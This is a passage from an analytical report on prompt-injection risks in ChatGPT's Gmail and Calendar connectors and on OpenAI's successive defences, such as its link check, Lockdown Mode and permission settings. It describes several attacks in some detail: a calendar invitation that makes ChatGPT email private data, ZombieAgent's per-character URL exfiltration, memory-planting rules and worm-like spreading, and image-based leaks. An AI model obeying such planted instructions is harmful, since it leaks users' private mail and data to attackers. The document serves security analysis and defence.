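The victim also had to click at least once to let ChatGPT send the emails, so the attack was not zero-click. SecurityWeek reported that the user must manually approve ChatGPT's actions, while Miyamura wrote of manual approvals "for every session", which may have meant that one approval could cover a whole conversation. The Decoder had reported that ChatGPT asked for confirmation before each action that changed data, and OpenAI described the same rule in December.

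Miyamura did not think the approval click would save many people. SecurityWeek quoted his prediction that ordinary users would trust the AI and "click approve, approve, approve" because of decision fatigue. This is plausible, especially when a user has just asked for help with a busy day and expects ChatGPT to use several tools, but he reported no test of it. A prompt that showed an unknown recipient and the text of a private email would give the victim a much better chance of stopping the attack than one that only named the tool. Neither SecurityWeek nor 3DTested described the prompt.

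EdisonWatch sells software that monitors how AI systems use company data and enforces rules on those systems, so Miyamura had a commercial reason to doubt that users can protect themselves. SecurityWeek also announced the company's open-source tool against such attacks in its article. The evidence for the attack is a short video, which shows that the attack worked at least once but not how often ChatGPT ignored the invitation.

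Very few people could have been victims at the time, because a victim needed developer mode, which was two days old, and a custom tool that could send email. It is hard to tell how many people could later use such tools, because OpenAI's pages conflict. In the December article, OpenAI wrote that Pro subscribers could connect custom tools in developer mode only for reading. The June 2026 copy of its developer-mode page offered Plus and Pro subscribers tools that could both read and write, as the original September 2025 documentation had.

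Neither SecurityWeek nor 3DTested printed a comment from OpenAI or Google on the demonstration. 3DTested relied on the two companies' help pages instead. It recommended changing Google Calendar's settings so that invitations from strangers do not appear automatically, though the text of those invitations could still reach the inbox.

### Who had been warned about the invitation

The launch documentation that VentureBeat quoted warned people who turned on developer mode about both prompt injections and malicious MCP servers. In Miyamura's demonstration, the tools worked as designed and the hostile text came from a calendar invitation. Developers who knew what a prompt injection was would have understood that the warning covered this, but others might have concluded that they only needed to choose their tools carefully.

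OpenAI's December article for administrators on full MCP connectors likewise describes prompt injection as a danger of connecting to "unsafe or untrusted MCP servers" and advises customers to connect only servers they trust. A company that followed this advice and connected a well-made email tool could still be vulnerable to Miyamura's attack.

### What automatic use changed

Automatic use lets ChatGPT read a mailbox or calendar without being told to, but not send anything. With OpenAI's own Google connectors and no developer mode, ChatGPT could carry out the first half of Miyamura's attack, reading the invitation and then searching Gmail, without the user selecting either service or approving either step. Before August, the user would have had to decide that a particular conversation needed the mailbox, whereas with automatic use they only had to ask a question such as what was on today's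 calendar.

A calendar also suits an attacker better than a mailbox. A hostile email has to resemble what the user asks about to be retrieved, but a question about a particular day should return every event on that day. The attacker chooses the date of the invitation and can send several.

Without a tool that could send mail, an attacker would have needed another way to get the data out. Zenity's image method would have worked if OpenAI's link check still had a gap by then. An attack that began with Miyamura's invitation and ended with Zenity's image would have required no upload, selection or approval from the victim. Neither Zenity nor Miyamura demonstrated this combination, and it may already have been impossible, because OpenAI was strengthening its link protections at about the time it introduced automatic use. The user's safety would have depended on those protections and on the model's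 training.

People could turn off automatic use while keeping their accounts connected. The August release note did not explain how, but 3DTested found the option in OpenAI's help pages, probably in September. In the December copy of the connectors article, OpenAI described automatic use as a way to avoid selecting sources by hand and gave no security reason for turning it off.

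## September 2025 to January 2026: a general explanation from OpenAI and a second Radware finding

By 18 September 2025, researchers had published attacks in which an email, a document or a calendar invitation made ChatGPT send private data to an attacker. A week later, OpenAI launched a feature that could read a user's Gmail and Calendar overnight without the user asking a question.

### Pulse

Pulse prepared a daily briefing for Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), ChatGPT did research each night based on its memory of the user, past chats and feedback, then presented the results as cards the next morning. Users could also connect Gmail and Calendar, which were off by default, and ChatGPT might then draft a meeting agenda or remind them to buy a birthday present. According to a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, users had to turn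 on a setting called "Allow proactive activity" for Pulse to read Gmail and Calendar.

In the launch post's section on limitations, OpenAI warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. OpenAI also wrote that topics passed through safety checks so that Pulse would not show harmful content. Those checks concern what appears on the cards and would not necessarily catch an email that makes ChatGPT open a web address while preparing them. OpenAI did not mention that danger in the post or the help page. The 25 September entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) does not mention Gmail or Calendar.

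Under automatic use, ChatGPT opened Maria's mailbox only after she asked it something, but with Pulse, a message that arrived in the evening could reach the model while she was asleep. Pulse also required memory, which OpenAI had switched off for ChatGPT agent in July so that attackers could not use prompt injection to steal what ChatGPT remembered.

It is hard to judge how much danger this added, because Radware, Zenity and Miyamura published no test of Pulse and OpenAI did not explain which web requests the overnight research could make. Pulse could not read users' mail unless they changed the default setting, which was a real protection. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks. It suggested that users ask for a daily digest drawn from their chats and emails, but again did not mention what a stranger's email might contain.

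### The November post

On 7 November 2025 OpenAI published *Understanding prompt injections*, a general explanation for ordinary users. It defined prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI" and compared it to phishing, with the AI as the target instead of a person. OpenAI wrote that the risk grows as AI systems gain access to more sensitive data and take on longer tasks.

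The comparison with phishing leaves out an important difference for people with a connected mailbox. They can learn to distrust a phishing email, but they may never see the harmful text in a prompt injection.

One of OpenAI's examples was a web page that tricks an AI into recommending the wrong apartment. In another, almost identical to Maria's case, a user asks an agent to respond to overnight emails, and one of them leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker. Altman had described something similar on X in July, but this example was on OpenAI's own site, in a post for general readers. It still involved an agent with broad instructions to act on email, so someone who only asked for summaries could conclude, as in July, that the warning didn't apply to them.

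OpenAI listed these protections:

- It trains models to recognise injections, partly through research called Instruction Hierarchy, which aims to teach models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. OpenAI called this a hard, open problem.
- OpenAI can quickly update the automated monitors that block attacks, and they can also catch people who use its platform to develop new ones.
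- ChatGPT asks users to approve certain links, and code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can change.
- ChatGPT agent still has the confirmation prompts and watch mode from its launch.
- Internal and external testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the products, and the bug bounty pays researchers who show a realistic way to expose user data.

OpenAI's November post lists these layers but gives no figures for how often attacks got through them. The system cards for deep research and ChatGPT agent had included test results, though limited ones. An undated OpenAI page on prompt injections has a shorter version of the same list.

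OpenAI advised users to give an agent only the access it needs, to read confirmation requests carefully and to prefer specific instructions over broad ones. Its example of limiting access was logged-out mode in its Atlas browser. It did not suggest the equivalent steps for connector users, which are turning off automatic use of Gmail or disconnecting an account between tasks.

The post describes AI tools that can "access your data in other apps" but does not use the word "connectors", although that was still the product's name. It does not mention ShadowLeak, AgentFlayer or Miyamura's invitation. OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale. This is better evidence on real-world use than the researchers could offer, because OpenAI can see what its own systems do, but "significant" does not rule out some cases.

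OpenAI wrote that when users connect ChatGPT to other apps, it explains what data ChatGPT may access, how it may use that data, and what risks could arise, "such as a site trying to steal your data". It also mentioned a link to safety advice. This is the best evidence that the connection screen carried some kind of warning by November 2025, and it weakens the case that Gmail users had no notice.

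OpenAI did not reproduce the screen or say when the warning first appeared. In the December copy of its connectors article, OpenAI described the set-up without mentioning any risks. The warning might have appeared only for some services. The example in the warning was a hostile website, and a person who connected a mailbox to get summaries might not think of an email as a website.

### ZombieAgent

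OpenAI had received a report of another working Gmail attack more than five weeks before it published this post. Zvika Babo of Radware, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, submitted the attack through Bugcrowd on 26 September, the day after the Pulse launch. Radware, which named the flaw ZombieAgent, wrote that Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and passed it to OpenAI. Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again on 28 October, after Radware asked about progress. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after Babo's report, compared with about seven weeks for ShadowLeak.

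The basic attack worked like ShadowLeak except in how it sent out the stolen data. OpenAI no longer let ChatGPT add anything to a web address, so Radware's email supplied a set of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could then spell out the stolen text by opening them one at a time, without changing any of them.

The trick had been public since Rehberger first tested OpenAI's url_safe check in December 2023, but the fix for ShadowLeak apparently did not address it.

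Radware also showed how the attack could outlast a single conversation. According to Radware, OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connectors apart by preventing ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connector, and from opening an attacker's web address that came from memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. In the demonstration, the victim uploads a file with hidden instructions that save two rules in ChatGPT's memory. The first rule is to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sends a message. The second is to remember any sensitive information the user shares. From then on, every new chat could leak data, and the attacker could change the instructions by sending another email.

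Bargury had already claimed in August that his attack could plant false memories. ZombieAgent added a link back to a mailbox that the attacker can write to at any time. Radware also used memory to cause harm without stealing anything, by altering a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice.

Radware's description of the barrier does not fully match OpenAI's help article. In the December copy, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might remember information it had found through a connector, which would be impossible if it could never use memory after a connector. Perhaps the rule applied only in some modes, or the article was out of date.

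The fourth part of Radware's research described how the attack could spread. The hidden email makes ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emails the same attack to each address. Because the server sends the emails, a read-only Gmail connector is enough. The attack would continue only through recipients who use ChatGPT with a connected mailbox, and Radware did not measure how far it would spread in a real organisation.

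Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. In its press release, Radware (2026) wrote that a single malicious email could start a "worm-like campaign" inside a company. That is fair for the spreading attack, but in Radware's detailed account the attack on memory began with a file the user had to upload. Pascal Geenens, a Radware vice president, also referred in the release to a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". The legal notice at the end classifies that claim as a forward-looking statement, so it is poor evidence that anyone had used the attack. Radware reported a 100% success rate for an improved version without giving the number of attempts, as it had with ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd's reproduction is stronger evidence that the flaw was real.

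Little is publicly known about the fix. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same date for it as Radware, and TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain how OpenAI fixed the flaw. OpenAI's release notes for 16 December announced a new image generator and did not mention a security fix.

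### How the link check works

OpenAI had promised in November to publish more about how it detects data leaving through web requests. On 28 January 2026 it released *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, together with a technical paper. In the post, OpenAI explained a check that works like this:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web much as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
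2. ChatGPT prepares to fetch an address, for example to read an article or display an image.
3. The system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. A familiar site is not enough, because the check applies to the whole address.
4. If the address is there, ChatGPT can load it automatically.
5. If it is not, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation, shows the address, and lets the user copy or open it.

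The reasoning is that an address that was already public, independently of any user's chat, is much less likely to contain that user's secrets.

OpenAI rejected the simpler rule of trusting well-known sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an attacker's server. AgentFlayer had exploited a related weakness in trusted domains. OpenAI also said a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would start clicking through them. In September, Miyamura had made a similar point about approval prompts. People could still start clicking through warnings for unlisted addresses, but they should see fewer of them if most ordinary pages are in the index.

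On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger welcomed the paper and called the check a significant improvement, though not a solution. His main reservation was that an attacker can still use one address per character if all the addresses are in OpenAI's index. Someone with a large website probably has enough indexed pages already, and thousands of them could stand for whole words. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this method. An attacker now has to publish the addresses in advance and wait for the crawler to find them, which takes more preparation than writing an email.

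Rehberger suggested stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or storing each response for a few minutes so that repeat visits don't reach the attacker's server. Either would make it harder to spell out a message with a small set of addresses. He had not checked whether OpenAI already did this. As he understood it, ChatGPT also treats any address the user types into a chat as safe for that session, which OpenAI's post does not mention.

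The check described in OpenAI's post may be the fix for ZombieAgent, but OpenAI did not mention Radware's finding there or say when the check took its current form. Rehberger dated an expansion of url_safe to around August 2025, yet Radware's attack worked in late September. If the check against public addresses was already running by then, it either did not cover the route Radware used or accepted Radware's addresses. OpenAI more likely extended or tightened the check by 16 December, but neither company has published anything that confirms this.

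OpenAI wrote that the check is meant only to prevent user data from leaking quietly through a web address, and does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The check has other limits for Gmail users. It would not stop a stranger's email from distorting a summary or planting a false memory, and it does not cover data that leaves as an email or as a query to a custom connector. In the post, OpenAI described attackers putting instructions in web content but did not mention that such instructions can also arrive through a connected mailbox. Its next step, Lockdown Mode, went further by restricting features such as web browsing. OpenAI announced it on 13 February, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

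### Connectors become apps

On 17 December 2025, the day after it fixed ZombieAgent, OpenAI renamed connectors "apps". In an April 2026 copy of its page for administrators, OpenAI said it made the change to create a more unified experience and told customers that existing functions would continue to work. In its release notes of 18 December, it announced a directory where users could browse apps and said it had updated references across its Help Center.

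Until then, OpenAI had used "apps" for the interactive services it introduced in October from companies such as Spotify, Canva and Booking.com, which users could open inside a conversation. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), also published on 17 December, opened the directory to submissions from outside developers, subject to review. The term now covered both these services and the Gmail connection, which brought private mail into a chat.

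This matters for security because these services share a conversation. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, counted 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026. They explain that every connected app shares one chat context with the user and the other apps, and describe an injection that enters through this context and persists in later turns. In such a chat, outsiders other than email senders could also put text in the same context as Maria's mail.

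OpenAI had an opportunity to add a warning during the renaming, when its staff were already editing the help pages. It is not known whether they did so in December, because no copy of the main page from the following weeks has turned up. The connectors article had no such warning on 6 December, and there was none in a copy from the same day of *Apps in ChatGPT and the Apps SDK*, OpenAI's separate page on interactive apps. That page covers what an app can learn about a user, including relevant parts of the conversation, memories and approximate location, and says that ChatGPT shows the app's privacy policy before first use.

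By 23 October 2026 OpenAI had merged the two pages into one, *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. The new page kept the apps page's passages on data sharing, including an example about designing a flyer for a dog-walking business, but dropped the older example about searching GitHub. It added that ChatGPT may ask for approval before reading information, and that allowing every action without confirmation "carries elevated risk". It still did not mention prompt injection. OpenAI more likely never added a warning to this page than added one and removed it by October 2026, since neither of the source pages had one and a company under pressure from researchers had little reason to delete it.

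### What one university told its users

Some institutions wrote their own guides to fill the gap. Carnegie Mellon University's *Use ChatGPT Edu Connectors* is undated and meant for people with accounts in the university's workspace. The surviving copy is from March 2026, but the university probably wrote it between August and December 2025, because it still uses the name "connectors" and describes the setting for automatic use.

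The guide's safety checklist tells users to connect services only when a task requires them and to review unknown sources before summarising them. It also tells them to name the source and the action they want in each request, to stop the chat if ChatGPT behaves unexpectedly, and to revoke a connector's permissions after a sensitive task. The guide explains that the documents and web pages deep research reads may contain hidden instructions that mislead the model or expose data.

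The most useful item is the instruction to deselect automatic use. Because it is listed as a precaution, readers could infer a security reason for it, which OpenAI's help article did not give.

Other recommendations in the guide would do less against the attacks that researchers had shown. Reviewing a document does not reveal white text on a white background, and by the time ChatGPT's answer looks strange, an attacker may already have the data. Clearing the browser's history would not remove a rule that an attacker had planted in ChatGPT's memory, because OpenAI stores memories on its own servers. The guide lists the web and documents as sources of hidden instructions but not email, even though it includes Google Mail among the connectors.

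## February to December 2026: Lockdown Mode, risk labels and rewritten admin guidance

In 2026 OpenAI was more open about prompt injection with administrators and people who handle sensitive data, and gave both groups new ways to restrict ChatGPT. The pages for people connecting a personal Gmail account changed much less.

### Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that blocks most of the ways data can leave a ChatGPT session. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that the mode was for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. At first it was available only in Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers workspaces, where an administrator had to create a special role and assign people to it.

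On 4 June OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. It now described the mode as an option for people who wanted ChatGPT to be more cautious with sensitive information or connected features. That description fits someone who wants ChatGPT to summarise their mail.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no request to an outside server. It cannot display images in its answers, run deep research or download files for analysis. Users cannot give network access to code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and code. These restrictions closely match the published attacks. ShadowLeak needed deep research to open a web page, AgentFlayer needed an image to load, and ZombieAgent needed ChatGPT to open a series of addresses on the attacker's site. OpenAI has not published a test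 of the mode against any of these attacks.

OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces them even if the model has been manipulated. They are hard safeguards in Bargury's sense.

Lockdown Mode does not keep hostile text away from the model. OpenAI wrote in the 3 December 2026 copy of its help page that injections can still appear in cached web pages or uploaded files and make an answer wrong. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quoted a similar passage from OpenAI eight days after the launch. The mode also leaves memory and file uploads unchanged. ZombieAgent's attack on memory began with an uploaded file, so an attacker might still plant a rule in ChatGPT's memory while the mode is on, and the rule could take effect in a later chat with the mode off.

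### Gmail, Drive and Calendar in Lockdown Mode

On personal accounts and self-managed Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks both live access to outside services and app actions that change data when they conflict with its protections. The December help page does not list the affected apps, but OpenAI's June announcement included live connectors among the features the mode limits or turns off, and ChatGPT reads Gmail and Calendar by querying Google live.

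Lockdown Mode originally made an exception for content that ChatGPT had already indexed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* and Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. Someone with a synced Drive could keep searching it. By 28 August, according to its FAQ on Google data, OpenAI had stopped offering individual syncing for Google apps, so the exception no longer helps most people with a personal account.

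Maria would probably have to choose between Lockdown Mode and her morning summary. She can turn the mode off for a single chat, but she would need to do that in the chat where ChatGPT reads the stranger's email. The mode makes more sense for someone who uses a connected mailbox occasionally and wants protection in every other chat.

In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable apps, and administrators decide which ones its users keep. OpenAI's guidance for administrators classes app actions as high or medium risk, with no low-risk group. OpenAI advises against any use of untrusted apps, and against write actions, which change data, if an attacker might see the result. Sending email to any address seems to fall under this advice, although OpenAI does not give that example. Reading data through a trusted app is medium risk because it exposes private data but creates no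 obvious way to send it out.

OpenAI's ranking leaves out the other danger of reading a mailbox, that it brings strangers' text into the session. As with the 2025 advice about MCP servers, emails can be unsafe even when they come through a trusted provider.

### How OpenAI described the risk

When the mode reached personal accounts, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it because it closed outbound routes without relying on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He added that its existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings did not robustly protect against a determined attacker. He quoted Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who wrote that the mode was not for everyone but was worth its drawbacks for people at elevated risk.

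Willison's inference is fair, though ordinary ChatGPT does have some protection from the link check, safety training and confirmation prompts. OpenAI does not promise complete protection even in Lockdown Mode, and warns that data could still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

On the same help page, OpenAI also changed its answer to the question of whether prompt injection is a major risk. In an earlier version quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that it "is not currently a major risk" but that its impact could grow. By 31 October, OpenAI called it "a known security risk when an AI system processes untrusted content". The earlier answer was about how much harm attackers were causing, and it was consistent with OpenAI's statement in November 2025 that it had not seen attacks on a significant scale. The newer answer omits that reassurance, but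 OpenAI did not explain the change, so it is not evidence that attacks had become more common.

### The argument for limiting damage

In its March 2026 post on designing agents, OpenAI explained why it would restrict what ChatGPT can do as well as try to detect hostile text. Early injections were direct commands, placed for example in an edited Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. As models got better at resisting, attackers turned to methods that work on people, such as giving a plausible business context and claiming authority. The email in Radware's research told the assistant it had full authorisation to process employee profiles. Because filters rarely catch such claims, OpenAI concluded that designers should expect some attacks to succeed and limit what those attacks can do.

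OpenAI compared the AI to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so it gives the worker rules, caps the refunds and flags likely phishing emails to limit the harm a deceived worker can do. OpenAI advised developers to ask what controls a human in the same job would have and apply them to the AI.

OpenAI combined this with the idea from software security that an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In Maria's case the source is her mailbox and the sink is a web request or an outgoing email. She can't stop strangers from writing to her, so the protection has to be at the sink. Willison reached much the same conclusion in 2025 from his three conditions for theft.

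OpenAI's trained model still obeyed Radware's email half the time, which supports the company's premise. But the comparison with refunds has a weakness. A cap on refunds works because a company can afford to lose a known amount of money, whereas a single leaked bank statement may be all the attacker wanted, so limiting the damage from a leak mostly means stopping it completely. OpenAI's link check tries to do this for web addresses, but it sometimes asks the user to confirm, and a busy user may not read the warning. The approach also does little about harm that needs no sink. For example, a stranger's email could make ChatGPT leave an urgent invoice out of Maria's summary without sending data anywhere.

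### Two versions of the admin article

In the April 2026 mirror copy of the admin article, OpenAI wrote that testing, monitoring and layered techniques reduced the risk of prompt injection, and that conversations using apps had "locked-down network access" that kept data between OpenAI and the connected tools. In the copy of 30 November, OpenAI still described testing, monitoring and layered safeguards, but added that these "do not eliminate third-party or prompt-injection risk". OpenAI also replaced the claim about network access with advice to review each app's permissions, enabled actions, access settings and terms.

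Another OpenAI copy, from 12 November, has the same wording, so OpenAI made both changes between 25 April and 12 November. They may have been part of a larger rewrite. OpenAI had reorganised the article around plugins by 7 September, as the Dutch version, *Beheerdersinstellingen, beveiliging en naleving voor plugins en apps*, shows.

OpenAI has not explained why it removed the network claim. It may have relaxed the restriction as apps became more able to act on outside services, or it may have decided that the claim was too broad. Its other pages support the second explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI still told users that ChatGPT could use connected data in web searches, which go beyond OpenAI and the connected tools.

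A 28 August copy of OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* makes the narrower statement that some connected sources restrict external web access. It does not name them, so Gmail users cannot tell whether the restriction covers their mail.

OpenAI described a firm protection in one sentence of the April text without defining its scope, as it had in the deep research system card. An administrator relying on that sentence could have concluded that an injection could not send company mail to an attacker. The November text is less reassuring, but it gives administrators a reason to use the other controls.

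The rewrite also changed OpenAI's account of defaults and logs:

- In April all apps were off by default for Enterprise and Edu. By November new workspaces on those plans started with a selected set of apps switched on, except in healthcare. OpenAI did not list the apps in the set, and existing workspaces kept their settings. Individual users may still have to sign in to connect an account, but new large customers no longer begin with every app off, which was one of the better arguments in defence of the 2025 launch pages.

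- In April OpenAI wrote that its compliance logs recorded all app calls. By November it wrote that coverage depended on the app and the workspace, and told administrators to check before relying on the logs.

### The App Security Whitepaper

The June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* is the company's most detailed account of how apps work and how a large organisation should introduce them. According to the whitepaper, ChatGPT's model never receives the access tokens for connected accounts. A prompt injection may therefore be able to misuse Maria's mailbox during a session, but it should not be able to steal the token and give an attacker lasting access.

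The whitepaper has about half a page on other defences against prompt injection, mostly the same layers as in OpenAI's November 2025 post: training, link controls, approval prompts and monitoring. OpenAI writes that training has "measurably increased resistance" but gives no measurements. It names AgentFlayer as an example of an attack that its monitors and tools can mitigate, which is weaker than saying they would stop it. The whitepaper does not mention ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent, which both used Gmail.

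The revision history lists updates in November 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, and none of the entries mentions the passage on prompt injection. If the list is complete, the passage was in the first edition, which OpenAI must have published between Zenity's talk in August 2025 and 19 November. Some administrators would then have had a description of the risk within months of the launch. But the passage uses the source-and-sink terms from the March 2026 post, so OpenAI may have edited it without recording the change.

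OpenAI writes in the whitepaper that ChatGPT requires the user's approval before it changes anything in an outside service. But two pages later, it explains that administrators can have ChatGPT ask only before important or sensitive actions, or allow broader use.

The whitepaper ends its guidance with a checklist. An organisation should set up single sign-on and company domains, test apps with a pilot group, choose which actions to allow and switch on logging. Restricting the inputs to risky actions and managing its own encryption keys are optional. The pilot group should include people with different levels of access, so that the organisation can check that ChatGPT shows each person only what they are allowed to see, a concern OpenAI's announcement also addressed in June 2025. The checklist does not suggest testing how ChatGPT handles a hostile email in a test mailbox.

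The advice on logging is more useful against theft. Each log entry can record what ChatGPT asked a connected app for and what came back, so an investigator might see that a request for a mail summary led to a search for a bank statement. But OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days and does not recreate old ones. A company that discovers a theft after two months will have the records only if it had been saving its own copies.

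### Who decides when ChatGPT reads or acts

By September 2026 users could choose how often ChatGPT asked before using a connected account. A copy of OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* from 1 September describes four settings:

- "Always ask" means that ChatGPT asks before reading information or making changes.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read without asking, but it asks before making changes.
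- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions by itself. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. OpenAI offers this only for some individual apps or accounts and warns that it "carries elevated risk".

The low-risk setting applies unless the user, the workspace or the app overrides it. OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include sending an email, deleting a file, changing sharing settings, making a purchase and sharing sensitive personal information. They don't include reading a mailbox, so by default ChatGPT probably still searches Gmail without asking. The October 2026 article on connected apps no longer mentions the switch for automatic use, and the closest option it describes is "Always ask".

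These defaults would give Maria some protection if a stranger's email told ChatGPT to email her bank details to someone, because ChatGPT would probably ask for her approval or refuse. A task that starts when a new message arrives also pauses if an action needs approval. App permissions do not cover a web request that carries the same details, so in that case she depends on the link check.

On eligible personal accounts, approval prompts can also include an "Always allow" button, which lets ChatGPT take supported actions in future without asking. OpenAI does not offer the button to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. Miyamura predicted that tired users would keep clicking approve, and one careless click on this button can remove many later prompts.

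Google's consent screen gives users less control than it appears to. According to a copy of OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* from 1 September, people connecting Google apps can leave some apps out, but they must approve every permission requested for the ones they choose. The Chinese version of OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* lists only one Gmail scope, the broad gmail.modify. Someone who only wants summaries therefore apparently has to let ChatGPT send email too, and rely on OpenAI's settings to prevent it from doing so.

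Administrators can turn individual read and write actions on or off and decide what happens when OpenAI adds new actions to an app. According to the whitepaper, allowing all current read and write actions also preselects automatic approval of future ones, so administrators who don't want that have to change the setting.

Enterprise administrators can also set limits on an action's inputs, which the whitepaper calls parameter constraints. They can allow ChatGPT to send email only to the company's own domain, or to search only messages from approved senders. The second rule comes closest to solving Maria's problem, because it could keep a stranger's email from reaching the model. But she would need an Enterprise workspace to use it, and it would be awkward for a business like hers, which needs to read mail from new customers.

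Enterprise workspaces with the feature can allow or block whole shared drives in Google Drive and control access to each person's "My Drive" separately, but they cannot exclude single folders or files. In April, organisations, including Business and Edu customers, could limit synced Drive content to particular folders and exclude file types. OpenAI had ended syncing by November, and the remaining controls were coarser. Outlook users can exclude emails by sensitivity label, but OpenAI describes no equivalent for Gmail or Google Calendar.

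Enterprise customers can also ask OpenAI to stop employees from connecting work accounts, including Gmail, to ChatGPT workspaces that the company has not authorised. Without this restriction, an employee could connect the company mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account and avoid all the workspace's controls. The restriction applies only to new connections.

### Is a person connecting Gmail now warned?

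OpenAI introduced Elevated Risk labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode. The label is a short warning with a shield icon that marks certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. In a copy of *Elevated Risk labels* from 7 June, OpenAI says that labelled features have risks, most commonly prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI's usual promises about its generally available services do not cover labelled features. OpenAI plans to remove a label once its safeguards have improved enough.

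The text was almost unchanged in the copy of 5 September, and OpenAI still did not list the labelled features. Its example is the setting that gives Codex internet access. For connected apps, OpenAI uses the phrase in its help pages only for "Allow all actions", not for connecting a mailbox or letting ChatGPT read it.

That is a narrow use of the label, because reading strangers' emails alongside private ones exposes users to the risk that OpenAI calls unsolved. Ordinary ChatGPT has ways to send data out, which is why Lockdown Mode exists. This weakens the possible defense that the labels are for features that connect to the network, and that reading mail is dangerous only when combined with a way to send data out.

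In its September instructions for connecting an account, OpenAI told users to pick the right account and review the requested permissions. The 18 November copy of OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* explains how to sign in, suggests prompts and covers missing files. Neither page mentions hidden instructions or data theft, and neither does the October article on connected apps. The Google FAQ still has only its general caution about sensitive data.

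On 16 November the *Connected apps* collection in OpenAI's help centre listed 42 articles. None had a title about prompt injection, and the collection did not include the articles on Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels. It had a setup article for Outlook's email and calendar but none for Gmail.

A reader can still find the warning by following links from the article on connected apps to the one on permissions, and then to the one on Elevated Risk labels, which is the first of the three to mention prompt injection. Maria might find it sooner if her firm has a Business workspace, because she would probably be its administrator and have a reason to open the admin article. ChatGPT may also show a warning on the connection screen, as OpenAI's November 2025 post suggested, but the 2026 instructions do not describe one.

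| Subject | Earlier text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|
| Admin article on prompt injection | Safeguards reduce the risk (mirror, April 2026) | Safeguards reduce the risk but do not eliminate it (November 2026) |
| Admin article on network access | "Locked-down" in conversations that use apps (mirror, April 2026) | Claim removed (by 12 November 2026) |
| Apps in new Enterprise and Edu workspaces | All off (mirror, April 2026) | A selected set on, except in healthcare (November 2026) |
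| Admin limits on Drive content | Shared drives, folders and file types, for synced content (mirror, April 2026) | Whole shared drives and My Drive, for Enterprise (November 2026) |
| Lockdown Mode page on prompt injection | "Not currently a major risk" (quoted by The Decoder) | "A known security risk" (by 31 October 2026) |
| User control over reading Gmail | Automatic use on or off (mirror, December 2025) | Four permission settings, including "Always ask" (September 2026) |
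| Main user article on connected accounts | No warning about prompt injection (mirror, December 2025) | None, but "elevated risk" for allowing all actions (October 2026) |
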